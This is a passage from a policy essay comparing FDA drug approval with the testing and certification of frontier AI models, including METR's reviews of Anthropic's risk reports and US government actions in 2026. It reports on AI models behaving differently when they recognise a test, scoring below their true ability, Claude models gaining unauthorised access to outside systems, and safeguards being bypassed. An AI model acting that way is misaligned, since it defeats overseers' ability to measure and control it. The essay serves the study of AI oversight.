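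Keeping the original targets matters because small changes add up. About 96% of the AI devices on the FDA's list reached the market through clearance, which depends on similarity to a device already on sale. Suppose a regulator used a similar rule for frontier models and let developers skip review for any update that increased the time horizon by 25% or less. On METR's trend, the time horizon grows by about 21% a month. A developer that released an update every month could skip every review, and after ten months its model's time horizon would be nearly seven times as long. To prevent this, the regulator would have to compare each update with the last version it had tested, not the last one released.

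### Models without a single intended use

Fibresolve does one task, so its makers can say in advance what a good update would achieve. A general-purpose model may be used for anything from drafting contracts to writing software, so nobody could list all its uses in a plan. Doctors who prescribe drugs off-label have medical training and could lose their licences, but most people who find a new use for a chatbot have no such training or licence.

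A regulator could base the approval on particular dangers instead of intended uses. For example, it could let a developer retrain a model, rewrite its instructions or add tools as long as the model stayed below a set level in tests of how much it could help with biological weapons. The safeguards would also have to keep blocking a set share of dangerous requests. The developer would run the tests before each change and keep the results for inspectors, and a model that crossed a limit would need a new review. This would preserve the most useful features of the FDA's plans, which are fixed limits and tests that both sides agree on in advance. The approval's value would depend on whether the tests could detect the dangers.

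The FDA's preference for a few specific changes would be harder to follow. A developer can predict the effect of a new filter reasonably well, but a lot of additional training may give a model abilities nobody planned. It would be safer to treat a heavily retrained model as a new product, even if the company sold it under the old name.

Intended use could still matter for products that businesses build on these models, such as a program that screens job applicants. The business could seek approval for that use, while the developer's approval covered the dangers common to all uses. But a developer that replaced its model could invalidate the approval of every product built on it. Developers would have to keep approved versions available long enough for businesses to test the replacement.

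An AI approval could also expire. The vaccine makers' licences under the 1902 Act lasted only a year. METR's doubling time can't by itself determine how long an approval should last, because it measures how quickly new models improve, not how quickly people find ways to get more out of old ones. A regulator could require new tests after a fixed period, and sooner if someone discovered a way around the safeguards or connected the model to much more powerful tools.

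How much evidence the regulator should require also depends on whether it can reverse its approval. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restore an earlier version for every user within hours, much faster than the FDA can retrieve pills from pharmacies. That would limit the harm from a mistaken approval, although Carpenter assumes in his 2004 model that a recall doesn't repair the regulator's reputation. If the developer publishes the weights, the regulator can't reverse its approval, so it has reason to demand much stronger evidence beforehand.

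## Can tests of a general-purpose model support a verdict?

Approving an AI model against particular dangers makes sense only if tests can detect those dangers. FDA reviewers can reach a verdict on a drug because its maker has tested it for a stated use, in a defined group of patients, against a comparison group. The trials measure an agreed outcome and give reviewers some idea of how often the drug does harm. AI testing has at least a rough counterpart to most of these conditions, but it is much harder to estimate how often serious harm will occur.

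### Uses and patients

FDA reviewers judge a drug for its stated use, but testers of a general-purpose model can instead judge whether it poses a specific danger. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks".

Once a danger has been named, testers can test for it, but a regulator still has to decide how much risk to accept. For a drug, that depends on the benefit of the stated use. But one AI model may help a laboratory look for cancer drugs and a student write a poem. A regulator approving the model must either accept the same level of risk for both uses or restrict the riskier abilities to certain users.

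Drug companies also choose whom to test, and the results apply best to similar patients. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is a sample of the requests that people make. From a sample of ordinary conversations, testers could estimate how often the model gives users a wrong answer, but they would learn little about a criminal who keeps rewording a forbidden request until the model complies. Patients, by contrast, don't search for the dose that will hurt them. To judge misuse, testers need to know the worst result a determined person can get, which they can't learn from an average over typical users.

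### Outcomes and comparisons

A drug trial can measure outcomes such as blood pressure or death. AI testers can't let a model attack a real power station, so they give it tasks that resemble parts of an attack. These tasks work like the surrogate endpoints in accelerated approval. AIDS researchers went on to count deaths, which is how they learned that CD4 counts could be misleading. Nobody can check a test for catastrophic AI behaviour in the same way, because no such catastrophe has happened.

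Some evidence has been much cruder than a set of tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

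METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons included its own later tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Such reports could appear only after release, so their absence could not have helped a regulator decide whether to allow the release.

Drug trials assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo. Testers can do something similar for a few AI dangers. They could ask volunteers to plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure, giving half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. The difference in the groups' results would measure how much the model helps.

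This design doesn't work for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, because there is no equivalent of a placebo. Testers often compare a model with earlier ones instead. METR found that Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, and that the improvement roughly fitted the existing trend. That comparison measures progress, but it doesn't establish that either model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) likewise used the company's experience with earlier models to argue that severe, unnoticed misalignment was unlikely in newer ones. That argument depends on how strong the evidence is that the earlier models had no such misalignment.

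### Liver damage, and harms without known odds

The liver breaks down many drugs, and some of them damage it. Carpenter and Ezell use liver damage as an example of a harm that regulators know how to look for. Researchers can define it, measure it and estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death.

FDA reviewers have an early warning sign for drugs that can cause liver failure. The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman observed that when a drug injured liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, between 10 and 50% of patients died. Reviewers therefore look for patients whose blood shows both liver injury and a build-up of bilirubin, the pigment behind jaundice, with no other explanation. Suppose two of 3,000 trial patients have this combination, and a tenth of such patients go on to liver failure. The drug would then cause liver failure in about one patient in 15,000, which is too rare for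 the trial to show directly.

AI researchers know of no sign that predicts a catastrophe this well. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators one of the greatest obstacles to regulating frontier AI the way the FDA regulates drugs. They refer to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities.

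Evaluators may fail to test for some dangers. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell see the same weakness in "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, because testers mostly look for problems that people have already imagined.

It can be hard to tell how common a problem is, even after real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A set-up error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million and found four, a rate of one in 120 million.

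The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower than the first, mainly because the wider search included many records unrelated to security tests. Neither rate would help much in predicting what a new model will do with different tools. The search was still useful, as reports of side effects are to the FDA. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered transcripts that its first search had missed, and it found the fourth case among them.

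A regulator can act without knowing the probabilities, for example by refusing any model that passes a certain test of weapons knowledge. But without them it can't compare expected harm with expected benefit, as the FDA tries to do. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against choosing the strictest response just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

Developers mostly give their own risk estimates in words rather than numbers. Anthropic judged severe, unnoticed misalignment across all settings "very unlikely" and thought its safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks outside researchers should put more effort into producing new evidence than into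 checking those claims.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a liver, which reacts to a drug the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, an AI model may behave differently when its instructions look like a test. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness. Carpenter and Ezell note that training could encourage it by teaching a model to behave well only in tests. Test questions can also leak into the training data, so that a model scores well because it has already seen the answers.

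In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's tests. Anthropic listed evaluation awareness among the limitations of its August report and acknowledged that it might be more common than the company believed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses it when explaining the limits of fixed tests.

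A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose a model behaves badly in a fraction *r* of real cases. It recognises a share *a* of tests and always behaves well in those. The rate of bad behaviour that testers see is then:

- *r*(1 − *a*)

If they see none in *n* tests, they can be 95% confident only that *r* is below about:

- 3 / (*n*(1 − *a*))

With a perfect score on 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.3% if the model recognises none of them and 3% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, the score provides no limit. Testers seldom have a good enough estimate of the share of tests a model recognises to correct for it.

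Drug researchers keep patients from learning who got the placebo. AI testers would similarly have to make tests indistinguishable from real work, or study the real work itself. OpenAI simulates ordinary use and monitors its models during training and when its own staff use them, so some of this evidence can be gathered before a public release. But staff may ask for different things than the public will.

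A model can also cause harm while treating a situation as a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

A model could also score below its true ability on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's argument about misalignment therefore begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. If that claim is wrong, low scores on other tests are less reassuring.

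### Tests that a model outgrows

METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested before. METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It had to base its conclusion partly on the existing trend and a little extra information from Anthropic.

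By September, METR was relying mainly on the developer's information and on background trends. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. FDA reviewers also depend on companies' data, but they can send inspectors to check it.

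Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Testers may fail to get a model to do something dangerous because they used poor tools or gave up too soon. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that red-teamers with greater access to a model could learn more about its worst behaviour. But a developer that wants good results has an incentive to limit testing, because a tester who stops after a day will usually report fewer problems than one who works for a month. The FDA reduces this problem by agreeing on a trial's design with the company in advance, and an AI regulator could similarly set a minimum amount of effort before testing begins.

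### METR's review of October 2026

METR had to reach a judgement despite these problems when it reviewed Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It thought the misalignment it knew about would do little harm and severe misalignment was unlikely to have escaped its notice. It also expected its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of any remaining danger.

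Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

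METR described the review as "relatively lightweight" because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

METR's best guess favoured Anthropic, but METR thought Anthropic had not proved its case. A drug application in this state would probably have failed, as the one for thalidomide did, because the company has the burden of proof. An AI regulator with the same evidence would have to refuse the release if the law made developers prove that the risk was low, and allow it if the law made officials prove that the risk was high. Better tests would make it less important who has the burden of proof.

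METR's main reason for agreeing was that the models' abilities were limited, which may also stop being true when a more capable model arrives. METR's hardest tasks had already failed to show the limits of Mythos 5's abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

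### What could an evaluator certify now?

An evaluator could make several kinds of statement about a model, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran this test on this version and got this result" | Full records of the test and the set-up | The test may measure the wrong thing |
| "The safeguards resisted this level of attack" | The attackers' skills, tools, access and hours | Better or more patient attackers |
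| "We looked for this dangerous ability and did not find it" | Hard tasks that the model failed, despite serious efforts to help it succeed | Better tools, or an ability that the model did not show |
| "This model is safe" | Evidence about every use and every serious danger | Anything that nobody thought to test |

An honest evaluator can already make the first statement about almost any model. The second is defensible only if it includes the numbers. Suppose skilled attackers find a way past a filter once every 500 hours of work, on average. A 100-hour test then has an 82% chance of finding nothing. If 1,000 equally skilled people each spend an hour a day on the filter after release, they will find about two ways past it every day. After a test that found nothing, the evaluator could accurately say that the filter "resisted 100 hours of skilled attack", but it would be badly misleading to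 leave out the hours and say that the filter "resists attack".

The third statement is most convincing when the model falls well short of the dangerous ability. METR's finding about research projects lasting several weeks is of this type, because METR names the ability and judges the model "likely" unable to do the work. As models get closer to having such an ability, the evaluator needs harder tasks and more time to justify the same wording.

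Nobody could responsibly make the fourth statement about a frontier model today, and the FDA doesn't make it about drugs either. But drug approval does include a judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks, which is missing from all of the narrower AI statements.

A regulator could still base a yes-or-no decision on narrow statements by setting a pass mark. For example, it might require a filter to withstand 1,000 hours of work by attackers the regulator had chosen. A model that passed would have met a legal requirement but might not be safe, just as the FDA authorises some tobacco products while warning that they are not safe.

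### A narrow finding that people read broadly

A seal on an AI model would invite the same mistakes that buyers made about the old "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act" labels and that many still make about FDA approval. Developers would have a reason to encourage these mistakes, because "independently tested" sells better than a list of what the testers didn't check.

Suppose an evaluator certifies that a model's filter for questions about biological weapons resisted 1,000 hours of attack. Criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, a use the evaluator never tested for. Many people will ask why a certified model could do this, and the evaluator may lose its reputation for getting results right even though its statement was true. A new evaluator also lacks two advantages that helped the FDA survive an embarrassment such as Aduhelm. Companies still legally needed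 the FDA's approval, and doctors could judge the agency by decades of other decisions.

The evaluator could reduce this risk by writing the limits into the seal itself, including the danger tested, the model version and an expiry date. It could also forbid developers from shortening the wording. Cotra recommends publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own view. That evidence would also help them tell competent evaluators from lenient ones.

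Publication has limits, though. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study of its research had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Readers might therefore have disagreed about the verdict even if they had seen everything. In addition, most buyers want a seal because they don't have the time or skill to study the evidence. A fuller explanation makes readers less likely to misunderstand the finding, but fewer people will read it.

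### Drug testing was crude too

Weak tests need not be a reason to wait. Drug tests were also poor in 1938, when the FDA first gained the power to refuse drugs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in pharmacology, statistics and cancer trials. The power to refuse drugs helped this development, because companies had to produce better evidence to get approval.

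An AI regulator with that power could have told Anthropic to repeat its survey with more people and better questions. METR could only recommend this, although it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report. A regulator could also require developers to pay for harder tests, which would ease the shortage METR ran into.

The comparison with drugs is only partly encouraging. The human body works much as it did in 1962, so what researchers learned from one drug helped them test the next, whereas a test that works on this year's AI models may not work on next year's. Drug regulators also learned from disasters, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst harms from AI could be hard to recover from. However, AI testers can repeat a test thousands of times within days, so they may be able to improve their methods much faster than drug researchers did.

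If the regulator started with crude tests, it might also have to reverse some of its early verdicts, as the FDA did when it re-examined the drugs it had let onto the market before 1962.

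## Has any AI evaluator begun to earn this kind of reputation?

The FDA built its reputation on a public record of decisions, visibly skilled reviewers, the involvement of outside experts, and its use of the power to refuse approval. No AI evaluator has all of these. METR has published detailed and sometimes unwelcome judgements of frontier models, but it can't stop a release. The US government took a leading model offline in June 2026, but it published no test results to justify the decision.

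### The American and British institutes

The British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The Trump administration renamed it CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, when the president told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

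Neither institute can block a model's release or require its developer to submit it. CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

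The two institutes have shown technical skill. In November 2024 they published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which American testers used publicly known tricks to get past the model's safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had released the model about a month earlier, so customers could not take its release as a sign that the institutes were satisfied.

In its best-known evaluation, published in September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to promote American AI. The tests may have been sound, but his use of the results made it harder for people abroad to see CAISI as a neutral judge.

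The UK institute gives its testing software away, so other evaluators can use and check it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it had attacked, and that one such attack took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. An evaluator can defend narrow, measured claims like these. But in its first published results, in May 2024, the institute identified five models by colour, not name, so buyers couldn't use the results to choose between them. The British government also said from the start that the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe.

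CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Drug companies pay the FDA more than that for three new drug applications. CAISI also lost two directors in 2026, one of whom the administration fired within days of hiring him. The head of its parent institute now runs CAISI temporarily.

### The order of June 2026

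In May 2026, Kevin Hassett suggested that officials vet AI models like drugs, after a month of alarm about Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 50 organisations that were using it to find and fix flaws in their software. The White House objected when Anthropic planned to add about 70 more, so officials were trying to influence who could use a model before they had any formal process for doing so.

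President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that he withdrew it at the last minute because he and his advisers had doubts and some technology executives opposed it. The version he signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days to examine a model, down from 90 in the draft.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of the order, Executive Order 14409. It sets out a voluntary process:

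1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The decision rests on classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
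3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before the first outside organisations get the model, and the public may not get it until much later. The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The NSA is a plausible judge of hacking ability, since its staff find and exploit software flaws. But the order does not assign it testing for biological or chemical dangers, and intelligence agencies usually keep their findings secret. CSIS also saw a risk that politics would outweigh expertise, because the order gave the White House chief of staff a role in designing the process.

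A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside the government. Some officials thought the order had given CAISI's work to another group.

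### How the government took Fable offline

Later in June, the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, but they can also cover foreign citizens living in the United States. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Anthropic found the rule too complex to enforce and shut both models down for everyone.

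Fable returned weeks later with stronger safeguards that limited what it could do and more often passed requests to a weaker model. The White House also reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on 9 July after working closely with officials.

Cato says another private company had told the government about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that officials had earlier tested the model with Anthropic and assured the company that it was safe. The government then justified the controls with spoken evidence and produced no expert report. Cato opposes this kind of regulation, and officials may have had classified evidence they couldn't share. But the Congressional Research Service and Fortune also describe the government forcing Anthropic to withdraw the model, so the shutdown itself isn't in dispute.

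The government had shown it was willing to refuse, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. But Kelsey could point to missing evidence that the company was legally required to supply, and birth defects abroad later showed what her refusal had prevented. The public doesn't know which test Fable failed or what change allowed it back. Even if the shutdown prevented a serious attack, few people would have reason to credit the government.

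After Fable, developers also had reason to doubt that the process was voluntary. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June that the White House was calling on Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models. Meta attended a meeting between officials and the industry in August.

### A framework that only its participants could read

The order gave agencies until 1 August to write the detailed framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official said the agencies had met the deadline but would not describe the contents. Only participating companies would see the details. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such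 an important technology.

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the White House framework for testing AI models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) explains that the nonprofit also asked for the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Days later the government handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, which Marcus discusses in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

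The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In the meantime, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. They agreed that frontier developers should have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A new White House group, the SI Force, has since given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford,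 2026).

CAISI has continued to work on methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the data company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks in October under a partnership with CAISI. Scale isn't fully disinterested, because Meta bought nearly half of it in 2025. In November, CAISI asked in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. Publishing methods lets other scientists judge CAISI's skill, but it doesn't show them what CAISI found when it tested a particular model.

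Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics feared that officials would soften or bury its findings to please the industry.

### Can secret standards build public trust?

A secret reviewer has trouble showing that it is doing more than waving models through. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a competent reviewer blocks 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 5% of the others. It would approve 86.5% of all models. A rubber stamp would approve every model. The chance of ten approvals in a row is then:

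- with the competent reviewer = 0.865¹⁰ ≈ 23%
- with the rubber stamp = 100%

An outsider who sees ten approvals and no reasons should therefore become more suspicious, since the odds that the reviewer is a rubber stamp have risen more than fourfold. A few refusals would rule out a rubber stamp but wouldn't show that the reviewer was fair. A reviewer that blocked 13.5% of models to punish companies it disliked would refuse as many as the competent one, and an outsider could tell them apart only from their reasons and test results.

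The NSA is justified in keeping its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to pass, and criminals might learn about flaws that nobody had fixed. These risks are a much weaker reason to hide the names of the participating companies, the legal basis for the process or how a company can appeal.

The FDA kept secrets too, leaving most of its refusal letters unpublished for decades, and it still protects companies' trade secrets. But companies knew what evidence the law required, outside advisers often debated difficult drugs in public, and the agency published its reasons for approving new drugs. Doctors could therefore judge many of its decisions for themselves, as they did with Aduhelm.

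The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests a way to check secret tests. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that the standards be assessed by research centres that work mainly for the government, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

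The FDA's 1990s experiment with MITRE, which agreed with the agency every time, is a small precedent for testing whether a second group of experts would reach the NSA's conclusions. The public would still have to trust experts it couldn't question, but these experts would at least be independent of the officials who made the decision.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR has less power than the NSA but a much better public record. In October it said that Anthropic's risk report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. It also publishes enough detail about its measurements of task length that several outsiders have reanalysed and criticised them. This kind of scrutiny helped the FDA's methods earn scientists' respect.

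In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements that OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within a scope that OpenAI has agreed to.

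The companies have different rights over what these evaluators publish, and government bodies face limits of their own.

| Evaluator | What the public gets | Can it block a release? | Who can hold back its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Test methods, but as of November 2026 no new reports on models | No | White House officials |
| NSA | Nothing so far about its classified tests | Not under the June order | The government |
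| UK AI Security Institute | Research and selected test results | No | The British government |
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | METR's own reports | No | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| The four evaluators inside OpenAI | Their own reports, within the agreed scope | No | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's new terms are better than those for some of METR's earlier work. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, although it didn't do so. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Even a narrow right to redact can matter a great deal if the confidential details are also the best evidence, as they were in METR's study of AI research at Anthropic.

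METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't lawfully send them away for reaching conclusions it dislikes. A closer parallel is the American Medical Association's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, which companies could ignore but federal officials often relied on. METR could gain similar influence if regulators, insurers or customers began to act on its reports.

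None of these evaluators has faced the hardest test of independence, which is to publicly tell a developer not to release a valuable model and still keep access to that developer's models. METR has come closest by publishing its disagreements with Anthropic. But it agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic could accept the criticism without giving up a release.

In 2026, OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI, a government evaluator, more money and support. This is a little like drug companies defending the FDA, but OpenAI risked much less because CAISI can't refuse to approve its models.

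Other groups want stronger evaluators than any that now exist. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted Congress to let states pass stricter rules. Such a mixed coalition could help defend an evaluator that depended on neither party.

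### What new laws could add

Members of Congress have proposed three main bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, none would override stronger state laws. These bills and other proposals would add different parts of what the FDA has.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main weakness |
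|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A requirement for approval before release | Officials would have to rely on today's tests |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for some third-party harm | Most of its measures would start only after 18 months |
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator that could evaluate and block models | No binding federal safety standards |
| *Certified Safe* | Checks that begin before training | The amount of computing power may be a poor guide to danger |
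| Accredited private evaluators | Standards and independent funding for evaluators | They couldn't block a model themselves |
| Gradual learning, as in California | Public safety plans and reports of incidents | Dangerous models could still go on sale |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as in effect making the Trump administration's current approach official. A law could also require the published standards and written reasons that were missing from the Fable case. An evaluator would then build a record of decisions that others could judge, but it would also be blamed for early mistakes before it had a reputation to protect it.

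Under the *Certified Safe* scheme, a developer would run the agreed tests after training and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would get a document stating the conditions for its release and the safety measures that had to continue, so the public could clearly see what the regulator had approved. The scheme copies aircraft certification, but aircraft engineers have much better tests. *Certified Safe* lists reliable experiments among its unsolved problems.

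The SAFE AI Act draft, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn about models that developers use only internally, and they would have legal backing that METR lacks. But most of the bill would take effect only after an 18-month delay. If the recent trend measured by METR continued, the length of task that models can do would double five times in that period.

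Private evaluators could start sooner, but someone has to choose and pay them. Developers' safety claims still rest on tests they run themselves or buy from evaluators they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A developer can therefore avoid a strict evaluator by hiring a more lenient one. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and fund them independently. This would be worth trying with the auditors that developers must hire by the end of December, because a company that picks its own auditor can greatly weaken the accord's third layer of protection.

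Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests before relying on approval. California's SB 53, for example, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information that the state can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that this approach helps governments that would otherwise have to choose between acting on poor evidence and waiting until someone gets hurt.

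Gradual learning suits a technology that is hard to test, and regulators could use reports of small incidents to improve their tests before a large one. This approach is riskier if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring approval first for the dangers that are easiest to test. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) proposes starting with cyberattacks, because a model either exploits a real software flaw or it doesn't. A successful attack is good evidence that the model has this ability, though a failed one is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

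### The case against AI licensing

Libertarian critics object to the idea of an "FDA for algorithms" as well as to the details of these bills. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) argues that AI is a general form of computing used in every industry. Deciding whether a self-driving car is safe takes different knowledge from deciding whether a hiring program is fair, and existing agencies already have much of that knowledge. R Street warns that an agency that tried to judge every use would become a "shadow legislator" with power over the whole economy. R Street would give difficult cases to the agencies that know each field.

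This is a strong objection to an agency that approves all AI. It is weaker against one that tests frontier models for a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because those dangers come from the model itself and aren't specific to one industry. When R Street wrote, models that could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems didn't yet exist. The agencies it wanted to rely on could still regulate cars, hiring and medicine.

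R Street also expects large AI companies to capture a new agency, helping to write its rules and possibly making them too expensive for new rivals. The history of drug regulation is only partly reassuring, because drug companies fought many of the FDA's powers but also supplied some of the standards they later had to meet. AI developers are already trying to shape the law. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, arguing that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

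Leaving AI unlicensed doesn't prevent this kind of influence. Technology executives helped delay the voluntary order in May, and under the accord companies can hire their own auditors. Independent funding, published decisions and limits on officials moving to the companies they regulate would help under either system, but rich companies would still find it easier to meet expensive requirements.

Cato worries most about political abuse. An official who can refuse a model can punish a company for its politics, and the danger is greater with AI than with drugs because people use AI to write and speak. There is evidence for this concern. Earlier in 2026, the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Months later, the administration took Fable offline without publishing its reasons. That doesn't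 prove retaliation, but without a public standard Anthropic had no good way to show whether it had happened.

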